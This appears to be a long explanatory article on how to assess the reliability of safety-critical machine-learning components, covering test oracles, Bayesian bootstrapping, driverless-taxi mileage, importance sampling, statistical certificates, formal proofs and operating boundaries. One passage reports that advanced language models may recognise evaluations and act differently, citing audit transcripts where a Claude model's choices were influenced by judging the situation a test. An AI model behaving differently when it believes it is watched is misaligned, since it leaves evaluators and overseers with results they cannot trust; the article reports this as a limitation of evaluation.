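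For conventional software, the oracle can often check an output against the specification. No specification defines which pixels in a hazy photograph belong to a runway, so testers need another reference, such as corners a person has marked by hand. If that person mistakes a taxiway for the runway, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same danger when testers write a second program to check the first, because errors common to both go unnoticed.

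An oracle may also check too little. In Sawada and Kasahara's tests, a run succeeds if the simulated objects end up in the required state within a set number of steps, so a run can succeed even if the robot arm hits something on the way. *RoboPRO* (2026), another set of simulated robot tasks, therefore records collisions separately and adds a stricter "hard success" rate.

Assessing each component separately can also miss failures of the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions among parts that each meet their own requirements. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, the aircraft's automatic flight-control function, as an example.

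An oracle that is slightly too strict does less damage. People spend time investigating its false alarms, but it does not make the component look safer than it is.

### Reusing the test set

A test set provides weaker evidence once developers have used its results to choose or improve a component. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the runway network, each of which misses three runways in 1,000 on average, and tests each version on a different set of 1,000 approaches. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the team reports only that version, readers will conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.3%, although all 20 versions have a miss rate of exactly 0.3%.

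Retraining on the failures makes a repeat of the same test even less reliable. If the developers add the missed images to the training data, the new version may pass because it has learned those particular images. The final estimate of the success rate has to come from trials that were not used in any earlier decision.

A high score on a familiar test such as LIBERO can mean little. Sawada and Kasahara also ran MINERVA, a controller with about half a million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest they tested. It succeeded in 93.9% of standard runs without reading the instructions, because its software converts each one into a task number. Larger controllers read the instructions but may not follow them. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that when researchers altered the task in the instruction, the typical failure was to carry out the task learned in training.

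Paraphrasing an instruction can make a controller perform worse. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rewording lowered the performance of one leading controller by 10 percentage points and of two others by more than 56. This weakness is not inevitable, because a design in which a separate planner interprets the instruction first showed no drop.

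### Simulators, updates and a changing world

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a failure can come from something the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulated robot arm may move the instant it receives a command, while a real one responds slightly late. When LIBERO-MOR added such delays to its tests, the seven controllers kept on average only 48% of their normal success rate, a drop that tests without the delays would not have revealed.

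The software tested can also differ from the software in service. Littlewood and Strigini note that testers often insert code to monitor a program's internal values. This code slows parts of the program, which can hide timing faults, and removing it before release produces a program that nobody has tested. Assessors in some safety-critical fields, including nuclear power, follow Littlewood's rule of treating a changed program as new. Even an addition to a part unrelated to safety can matter if it changes how often the safety functions are used.

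A model's name is a poor guide to whether earlier test results still apply. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. About a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, AISI tried a newer version with the same name on a simulated computer network that no model had broken through before, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated what the newer version could do.

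Advanced language models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which AISI calls an important limitation of its own evaluations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and that this influenced a choice it made.

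An unchanged component can become less reliable when its surroundings change. An airport may repaint its markings, replace its lights or open a taxiway parallel to the runway. Test results from before the change come from conditions that no longer exist, and adding them to newer results makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

### What an average hides

Even an accurate average success rate may not match the rate in any particular situation. In *JevVLA* (2026), a baseline robot controller succeeded in 79% of about 10,000 altered LIBERO tasks. Its success rate was 89% with new background textures but 65% when the arm started from a different position.

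Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep such differences visible. Engineers first divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night" or "clear day", and count the component's successes r and failures s in each. With the settings used in their evaluation, the estimated success rate for a situation is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2),

and the uncertainty attached to it is 2/(r + s + 2). With no data the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1, the highest possible value. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, the method divides the result among the candidates. A failure that happened in rain with 80% probability adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy record and 0.2 to the dry one. Weighting each situation by how often it occurs then gives an overall estimate. The data can come from "shadow mode", in which the component runs in a real vehicle without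 controlling it.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a neural network that finds objects in photographs of road scenes from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. They counted each person pictured as one trial.

| Situation | People present | People found | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
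| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The foggy cases make up less than a thousandth of the data, so the average would be almost the same without them. If the 22 people were independent trials, the true detection rate in fog could be from about 8% to 45%, still well below the rate on a clear day. But several of them may appear in the same photograph, so the evidence is probably weaker than 22 independent trials would provide. A truck on a foggy night appeared only once, and the network missed it. The method estimates a 33% detection rate for this case with an uncertainty of 0.67, so engineers know almost nothing about it. They can collect more foggy images or avoid using the detector in fog.

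When Herd and colleagues combined the separate records, they got the same overall detection rate of 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. This larger uncertainty accounts for the limited evidence from rare situations and for not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. They also simulated 5,000 uses in eight situations with known failure rates, and the method recovered those rates. The simulation tested the method's arithmetic more than its value in practice, because the simulated failures followed the method's own assumptions.

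Those assumptions are demanding. The failure rate has to be constant within each situation, but a detector may do much worse at night with people in dark clothes. The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones, and it counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead. Dividing the situations more finely would help, but their number soon becomes unmanageable. Ten conditions with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations, and showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each would take about 177 million failure-free trials in total. The records also leave out situations that nobody thought of.

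### Attackers choose the situation

Herd and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks from their method, and any method that relies on a fixed failure rate has the same limitation. An attacker looks for a network's weaknesses and exploits them, whereas snow and fog occur independently of those weaknesses. Suppose the runway network misplaces the corners in one image in a billion. Ordinary flying will almost never produce such an image, but a person who discovers one and can recreate it with lights or paint on the ground can make the network fail on every approach. In the formula for the operational profile, this puts all the weight on a situation with a failure rate of 1.

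An attacker with a copy of the network can search for weaknesses in private. If the network fails on one input in a million, three million random tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and a search guided by the network's responses may need far fewer. The attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. The same trick may also work on every aircraft that carries the network. Even a long record of random trials without a failure gives no protection against this. Security testers instead have to estimate how much time, skill and access an attacker would need, and that estimate can change as soon as someone finds an easier method.

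## Can prior evidence, simulation or proof make up for the missing tests?

Regulators approve airliner software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. They rely partly on evidence from before the tests, such as how the developers checked the code against its requirements. Bayes' theorem can combine that evidence with a failure-free test run, and together they support predictions of failure-free operation over a longer period than the run alone would.

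### Starting from prior confidence

Bayes' theorem usually needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend such a detailed list. **Conservative Bayesian inference** needs much less. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies it to driverless vehicles. The engineer supplies one number, the confidence P that the system has no dangerous design faults. For everything else, the calculation takes the worst case that fits the evidence.

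Suppose P is 95% and the system has just run for n hours without a failure. The chance that it survives another 10n hours follows in four steps:

1. A system without faults survives any period. If the system does have faults, and they make it fail at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving n hours is e^(−λn). Call this x. Its chance of surviving 11n hours is then x¹¹.
2. Before the test, the overall chance of surviving n hours was 0.95 + 0.05x, and the chance of surviving 11n hours was 0.95 + 0.05x¹¹.
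3. Since the system has already survived n hours, its chance of surviving 10n more is the ratio

   R = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

4. Nobody knows λ, so the engineer uses the value that makes R smallest. This is about 0.24/n, which gives x = 0.784 and R = 0.964.

A much higher failure rate would probably have shown up during the test, and a much lower one would rarely cause a failure in the next 10n hours, so the most damaging rate lies in between. Spreading the 5% over many possible rates cannot make the answer worse, because the result is then a weighted average of the R values for the individual rates.

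The worst case is therefore a 96.4% chance of surviving another 10n hours. This is the calculation behind a rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby, that n failure-free hours make another 10n likely for an engineer who starts with 95% confidence. The same steps give the worst case for other starting points:

| Prior confidence in no faults | Chance of surviving the next n hours | The next 10n hours | The next 100n hours |
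|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 80% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 80.9% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

For long predictions, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Someone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults is already at least 95% sure that it will survive the next 10n hours, and the test raises this by only 1.4 percentage points. Without any prior evidence, the formula behind the even-odds result gives the same system a one in eleven chance of surviving that long. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not create evidence from nothing.

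The most damaging failure rate also depends on what is being predicted. For a prediction about the next n hours, it is about 0.7/n, roughly three times the value for the next 10n hours. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that, in general, different predictions have different worst-case priors, so an engineer cannot work out one pessimistic prior and reuse it for every prediction.

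The calculation treats the hours as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who cannot rule out that one success makes the next more likely. A very long run without failures could then mean that the system is excellent, or that it is slightly worse than required and its successes come in long streaks. An assessor who always takes the more pessimistic view can become less confident that the system meets its target as the run gets longer.

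### Expanding a fleet one year at a time

**Bootstrapping** means using safe operation on a small scale to justify operation on a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how it could work for a system that must eventually run for a billion hours. Only a few copies are in service in the first year, so the owner needs confidence for perhaps 100,000 hours. With a strong prior, 10,000 hours of testing are enough. The first year's experience then supports a prediction about the second, when more copies are running. If annual running time grew tenfold each year, it would reach a billion hours in the fifth.

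Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet may grow. They take a prior of about 92%, which gives 95% confidence of no accidents over a further distance five times that already driven. If the number of vehicles stays the same, one year without accidents gives this confidence for the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, so the first year gives this confidence for only h more years, where (1 + h)² = 6 and h is about 1.45. Opening a second, identical factory after five years would immediately cut the period covered from 7.2 years to 5.8.

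Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that bootstrapping from test miles exposes road users to undue risk while the evidence accumulates. He makes the same objection to phased releases of new software and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect". According to a short summary of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), testing without a driver on board is unsafe and bootstrapping does not fix that. A company with no good reason to trust its cars may not learn that they are dangerous until one of them hurts somebody.

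Bloomfield and Rushby reply that bootstrapping is sound if it starts from a justified prior, and report that Koopman accepts this. They concede that early users run a greater risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the early risk is already tolerable and experience then reduces the estimate further. The arithmetic gives them some support. With a justified 95% prior, the chance that a design fault ever causes an accident is at most 5%, however large the fleet becomes. This is comparable to the aviation target, which allows each catastrophic failure condition a one-in-ten chance of occurring over a fleet's life.

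But if the system does belong to the unlucky 5%, nothing in the prior limits how dangerous it is. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put numbers on this. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a new aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight, and is certain that it is no more than 10⁻³. The upper limit on the risk of the next flight is

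0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the safety argument is wrong. Tightening the claim to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% would cut the limit tenfold. Safe operation lowers the limit too, but slowly. With 80% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵, it takes about 1,000 accident-free missions to bring the worst-case risk down to 10⁻⁴.

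Koopman's concern about the early period therefore stands, and he recommends better grounds for confidence before launch. He would bootstrap on the safety case (the vehicle's assurance case) rather than on mileage. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) combine a feasible amount of testing with engineering rigour, a strong safety culture and a commitment to act on reports from the road. They would accept less certainty at launch in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on engineering evidence from before launch, so the dispute is only about whether a particular company has such evidence.

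### What could justify the prior for a neural network?

The assumption of no faults is usually false for a network like the runway detector, because tests have already shown failures. A single observed failure reduces confidence that a system has no faults to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. Bishop and colleagues accept that a claim of zero failures is generally implausible for the control functions of driverless vehicles, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning.

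They suggest a weaker claim, that the failure rate is very low, and give an example of how a company might use it. The evidence would come from laboratory tests of the learned components, checks on the safety monitors, simulated driving, closed test tracks and experience with similar vehicles. If this evidence makes the company 80% confident that its car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of no accidents during road testing, the method lets it drive a further three times the distance it has already driven. It could run one car for a month, three cars in the second month and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months would allow 39 more, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

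This works only for a short time. At 10,000 kilometres a month, 100 car-months come to a million kilometres, over which even a car that meets the claim has a 1% chance of an accident. Beyond that distance, the company can no longer treat the claimed rate as if it were zero. The prediction can also never be better than the claim. If an engineer starts by claiming a failure probability below one in 1,000, the worst-case calculation will still use a probability of one in 1,000 after a billion successes. To improve the prediction further, the company needs other kinds of new evidence, such as further checks of the software.

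The example also leaves open where the 80% comes from. For conventional software, an assessor could look at how often approved systems later turned out to have dangerous faults, and Bishop and colleagues urge companies and regulators to collect that history. It includes the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy it. Neural networks in critical roles have a much shorter history. A developer also cannot get strong confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ from test scores, because the prior is needed precisely when there are too few tests.

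A strong prior is easier to justify for a simpler part of the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes pairing the learned driver with safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues describe, for example, a laser scanner that detects a fixed obstacle and brakes if the vehicle approaches it too fast. On a mining truck or a factory crane, such a device might be simple enough to justify high confidence that it has no faults. They do not expect the same for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations are more varied and stopping is not always safe.

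### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Driverless taxis offer the best test of how much operating experience can show. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers (*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2016). The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The goal looked remote at the time because, by RAND's count, the Google project that later became Waymo had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

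A strong prior would shorten the required distance. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles would be enough for someone already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. A single death would lengthen the required distance to about 435 million miles by the standard formula. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. In an episode of the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman concludes that it would take about a billion miles to really know.

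The largest published record now approaches the RAND figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The crash counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected with human drivers (approx.) |
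|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

These numbers are large enough to settle the comparison with human drivers for injuries on the roads where Waymo drives. Even with only three crashes in the most serious category, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human figure. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human rate at intersections and 48% lower for front-to-rear crashes.

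Deaths are harder to assess, because Waymo's most serious category combines them with serious injuries, and because human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that it matches the national average. To show a rate ten times lower, it would need 2.75 billion miles without a death. The national average is also a poor comparison for a city taxi, and Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

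The human figures are estimates too. Waymo raises the any-injury rate because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, but it makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. It also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, though it cannot yet allow for the time of day. The company does the analysis itself, using crash reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

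The record provides little evidence about roads unlike those in it. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cars have also changed. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes the same system, used in the same way. Regular software updates make the fleet a series of different systems, and 271 million miles is their combined total. By Littlewood's strict rule, only the miles since the last change would count.

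The miles also came after the decision to remove the driver, so they could not have justified that decision. Waymo acknowledges this. It uses a safety case to decide whether new software is ready, and treats the crash record as a check on that process.

Because fatal crashes are so rare, developers look for evidence in more frequent events, such as interventions by a safety monitor, but this evidence needs detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or steps in. The log contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures but not how many were missed dangers. They found that even conservative use of coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.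 It can also be hard to tell which decisions were failures. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which again requires a model of the road.

### Simulating rare failures

Random simulation wastes most of its effort when failures are rare. **Importance sampling** saves that effort by making difficult conditions common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of condition x in real use, and g(x) its probability in the simulator. Each failure then counts as f(x)/g(x) of a failure. With N simulated runs, the estimated failure probability is

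p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that failed.

If the simulator produces a certain kind of fog a thousand times more often than it occurs in reality, a failure in that fog counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose haze follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the runway network fails whenever the haze exceeds 4.75, which happens on about one approach in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million approaches to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. If the engineers raise the simulator's average haze to 4.75, about half of the approaches fail, and with the correction about 540 approaches give the same precision.

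The estimate still depends on the simulator's model of the weather. If real haze has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the network fails about eight times as often as estimated. Few weather records are good enough to detect such a difference so far from the average, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Errors in how the simulator renders haze, or in how its camera responds to haze, affect the estimate in the same way.

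Engineers also have to know which conditions the simulator should concentrate on. Suppose the network also fails when low sun shines on a wet runway. A simulator that concentrates on haze will seldom produce that combination, and the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. Automated searches for failures reduce this danger, but they can miss a small region of failure conditions.

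Durand and colleagues used a similar idea in their simulated landings, but their network failed about once in 170 approaches, often enough for ordinary random simulation to find the failures quickly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the approach works at failure rates of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, where reducing the number of simulations would matter most. Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling has reached tests of complete driving systems, and that methods of this kind typically need a validated simulation model. Validating a model becomes harder as failures become rarer, because there are fewer real cases to compare it with.

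### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify neural networks by measurement. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand, such as glare or camera noise. The developer would then estimate how often disturbances in that range make the network fail. For this, Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which needs no access to the network's internal workings. It has four steps:

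1. Take one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many copies with small random disturbances.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. From the fitted curve, calculate the probability that a random disturbance would push the wrong answer's score over a chosen limit.

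An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many images of the same category and averages the results, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error for that average.

RoMA's fitted curve makes it possible to estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample, but relying on the curve this way is also the method's main weakness. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 disturbed images will seldom include a score beyond three and a half. Even if a test shows that the curve fits the sampled scores well, it may not fit at the far end, where a few unusual disturbances could make failures thousands of times more common than the curve predicts. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified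 as a result.

The evidence for RoMA comes from much less demanding cases. Levy and Perl report a comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, small enough for another program to calculate the exact proportion of disturbances that cause a failure. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test on language models with random typing errors, it estimated success rates of 94.44% and 93.94%, where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in that kind of test often fail the check for normality, so the formal guarantee does not hold even though the estimates were close. An error of 0.17 percentage points is very good for a success rate of 94%, but it is 1.7 million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

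Levy and Perl nevertheless use 10⁻⁹ as the target in their main example, an automatic braking system, and say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. They do not carry out the calculation. With n samples and a permitted error probability α, the margin is

√(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. Even if every sampled image has a measured failure probability of zero, the margin must shrink to 10⁻⁹, which takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images per second would need about 73,000 years.

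Hoeffding's inequality requires more images than necessary here because it allows for scores that vary widely between 0 and 1, while the scores of a very reliable network are nearly all close to 0. If each image is simply marked pass or fail, the zero-failure formula requires far fewer images, about 4.6 × 10⁹, which the same computer could process in 77 minutes. But the developer would still have to collect billions of independent, correctly labelled images in the proportions found in real use.

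The certificate would also cover less than the braking system needs. gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the network misses in the original photograph. The units differ too, because the target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, while gRoMA measures the share of disturbed images that cause a failure. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for it.

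It is still useful to separate, as Levy and Perl do, the question of how much risk is acceptable from the question of whether a network meets that limit. A regulator has to set the limit before anyone can judge a network against it, and Levy and Perl would have it set publicly and in advance. For a target of one failure in 1,000, a gRoMA-style certificate would need about 2.3 million images by Hoeffding's inequality, and a zero-failure test would need about 4,600.

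### What a proof about a network covers

A formal proof covers every input within a stated range, including those nobody would think to test. The best-known example for neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In its experimental neural-network version, each network receives a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and scores each possible piece of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict". Levy and Perl recount how Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a computer could check such networks against exact safety properties. One property is that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network never scores "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

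The proof is possible because each neuron in these networks just adds up its inputs with fixed weights, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Once the program assumes a particular combination of neurons is passing on their totals, the network reduces to linear equations, and the program can check whether any input violates the property. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. That is too many to try one by one, so the program looks for contradictions that rule out huge groups at once. If no combination allows a violation, the property holds for every input in the range. Otherwise, the program produces an input that violates it, which is also useful to the developers.

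Network size severely limits exact verification. The problem is NP-complete, and the computation required by known exact methods can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Levy and Perl (2026) put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Counting exactly how many inputs violate a property is harder still. In the comparison with RoMA, the exact counting program took hours on the 300-neuron networks and exceeded its 24-hour limit on slightly larger ones.

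Other tools give up some precision to handle larger networks. They calculate upper and lower limits for each layer's outputs without working through every combination. If the limits on the final output stay within the safe range, the tool has proved the property. But the limits tend to widen from layer to layer, and if they become too wide, the tool can neither prove the property nor find a violation. These tools work best when the range of inputs is small, which restricts what developers can prove about a large network that processes camera images.

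A second difficulty is that nobody can write "an image of a runway" as a range of pixel values. ACAS Xu avoids this because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds. For a camera network, developers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one photograph with a known correct answer, allow every pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, and prove that the network's answer stays nearly the same.

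A small change in the world can cause a large change in pixel values. If the camera turns just enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the scene is practically unchanged, but a pixel at the edge of the runway may go from dark tarmac to bright grass, far beyond the range in the proof. A layer of snow changes most of the image. A proof for 10,000 photographs therefore covers only 10,000 small neighbourhoods of pixel values, and the images from the next real approach will almost certainly lie outside all of them. If a photograph is labelled wrongly, the proof only guarantees that the model gives the same wrong answer throughout that photograph's neighbourhood.

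Even the ACAS Xu proofs depend on the rest of the aircraft. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can satisfy every property and still give advice that leads to a collision. The properties also cover only selected situations, and avoiding bad advice in those does not guarantee that the whole flight is safe. Proof is most useful where the inputs are a few trustworthy measurements and the rule is short, so it suits a simple guard much better than a network that processes camera images.

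## How does limiting where the component may operate reduce the risk?

An operating boundary, called the operational design domain in driving, sets the conditions in which operators may use a component. It can reduce the failure rate without any change to the component. In the earlier example, snow on one approach in five raised the runway network's miss rate to twenty times the limit. If the airline forbids the network on snowy runways, the rate falls to 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the limit. Snowy approaches then need another landing aid, and someone or something has to recognise snow.

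A boundary also makes a claim about the component easier to examine. Nobody can list every situation covered by "the network finds runways", but if the claim covers only marked runways, in clear daylight, from within three nautical miles, testers can sample those conditions and an assessor can look for counterexamples. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such limits reduce what developers have to demonstrate. They add that the system must then detect whether it is inside the boundary, and that developers must justify confidence in that detection too.

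### Writing the boundary

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD, a format for writing boundaries that both people and computers can read. It sorts conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects. For the landing system, these would include the airport and its runway markings, the weather and light, and any vehicles on the runway. A complete boundary also covers the state of the machine, such as a clean and working camera, and the permitted tasks, such as landing but not taxiing. Some limits depend on others, so the highest safe landing speed, for example, may depend on visibility.

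A component often needs tighter limits than the aircraft that carries it. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A drone stood in for an air taxi, and a neural network searched its camera images for people on the landing pad.

| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
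|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera tilt | up to 45° either way | up to 10° either way |
| Place | the airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The aircraft's limits also required daylight and good weather. The team based the network's limits on the available training data and on engineering judgement. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes a person's outline. At 70 metres the drone may keep flying, but nobody should rely on the network to find people.

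### Fences, tracks and micro-ODDs

A **geofence** is a virtual boundary. The system uses satellite navigation to check whether it is inside. In the DLR flights, the geofence kept the drone over the airfield, where the background was uniform, and away from the trees, streets and houses beyond, which make people harder to pick out. A geofence therefore limits what the camera is likely to see without the system having to interpret the image.

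A dedicated track reduces the risk further because physical barriers also keep out other traffic and pedestrians. Engineers then control much of what happens around the vehicle as well as where it goes. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is workable for a geofenced vehicle with a conventionally engineered guard, but they are more cautious about cars on open roads.

Even on open roads, engineers can divide a large boundary into small regions called **micro-ODDs**, each with its own rules. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, illustrate this with the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. If both travel at speed v, the minimum is

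d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B),

where ρ is the reaction time of the car behind, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the weakest braking it can count on, and B is the strongest braking by the car in front. Take a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 0.3 g and a front car that can brake at 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the car behind can brake at 0.6 g, it needs a gap of about 40 metres. On ice, where it may manage only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres.

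A single rule for all roads would have to require the distance needed on ice even on a dry summer day. With micro-ODDs, the car keeps the longer distance only where ice is possible, and the formula proves that the gap is sufficient as long as conditions stay within the region's limits. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. If it uses the dry-road distance on ice, it leaves 40 metres when it needs 695.

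Koopman and colleagues would therefore base the choice of region on what is likely as well as on what the sensors detect. In near-freezing temperatures, a car approaching a bridge would switch to the icy region before detecting any ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow down in case a child followed. If none of the normal regions covered the conditions, the car would enter a defensive region, where it would usually stop.

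Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each micro-ODD its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard could be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, cameras that look further ahead could control the speed. Each guard would have a narrower job, which should mean fewer false alarms and less abrupt interventions. A separate detector has to select the guard, and they think its task may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

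### Detecting an exit

The system rarely has the correct answer to compare with the component's output. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that monitors often have to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the inputs. If the component has an operating boundary, monitors can check the measured conditions, the input itself, or what happens inside the model.

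Direct checks compare measurements with the written limits. The DLR drone's satellite receiver gave altitude relative to a standard model of the Earth's shape, not height above the ground, so the monitor subtracted the terrain's elevation, taken from a map, and checked that the result was between 20 and 50 metres. Engineers can verify a rule this short by conventional methods.

To test whether the limits mattered, Torens and colleagues made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the boundary. They used mannequins instead of people and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the boundary, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins. The size of the improvement depends on how many flights the team made outside the limits. The network still missed 13% of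 the mannequins within the boundary, so the limits excluded hard conditions but did not make it reliable enough to protect people.

**Detectors of unfamiliar inputs** compare each input with the training data. The DLR team measured four properties of every image: brightness, colour saturation, the proportion of pixels on edges, and entropy, which is low when most pixels have similar shades of grey. If p(i) is the proportion of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is

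H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

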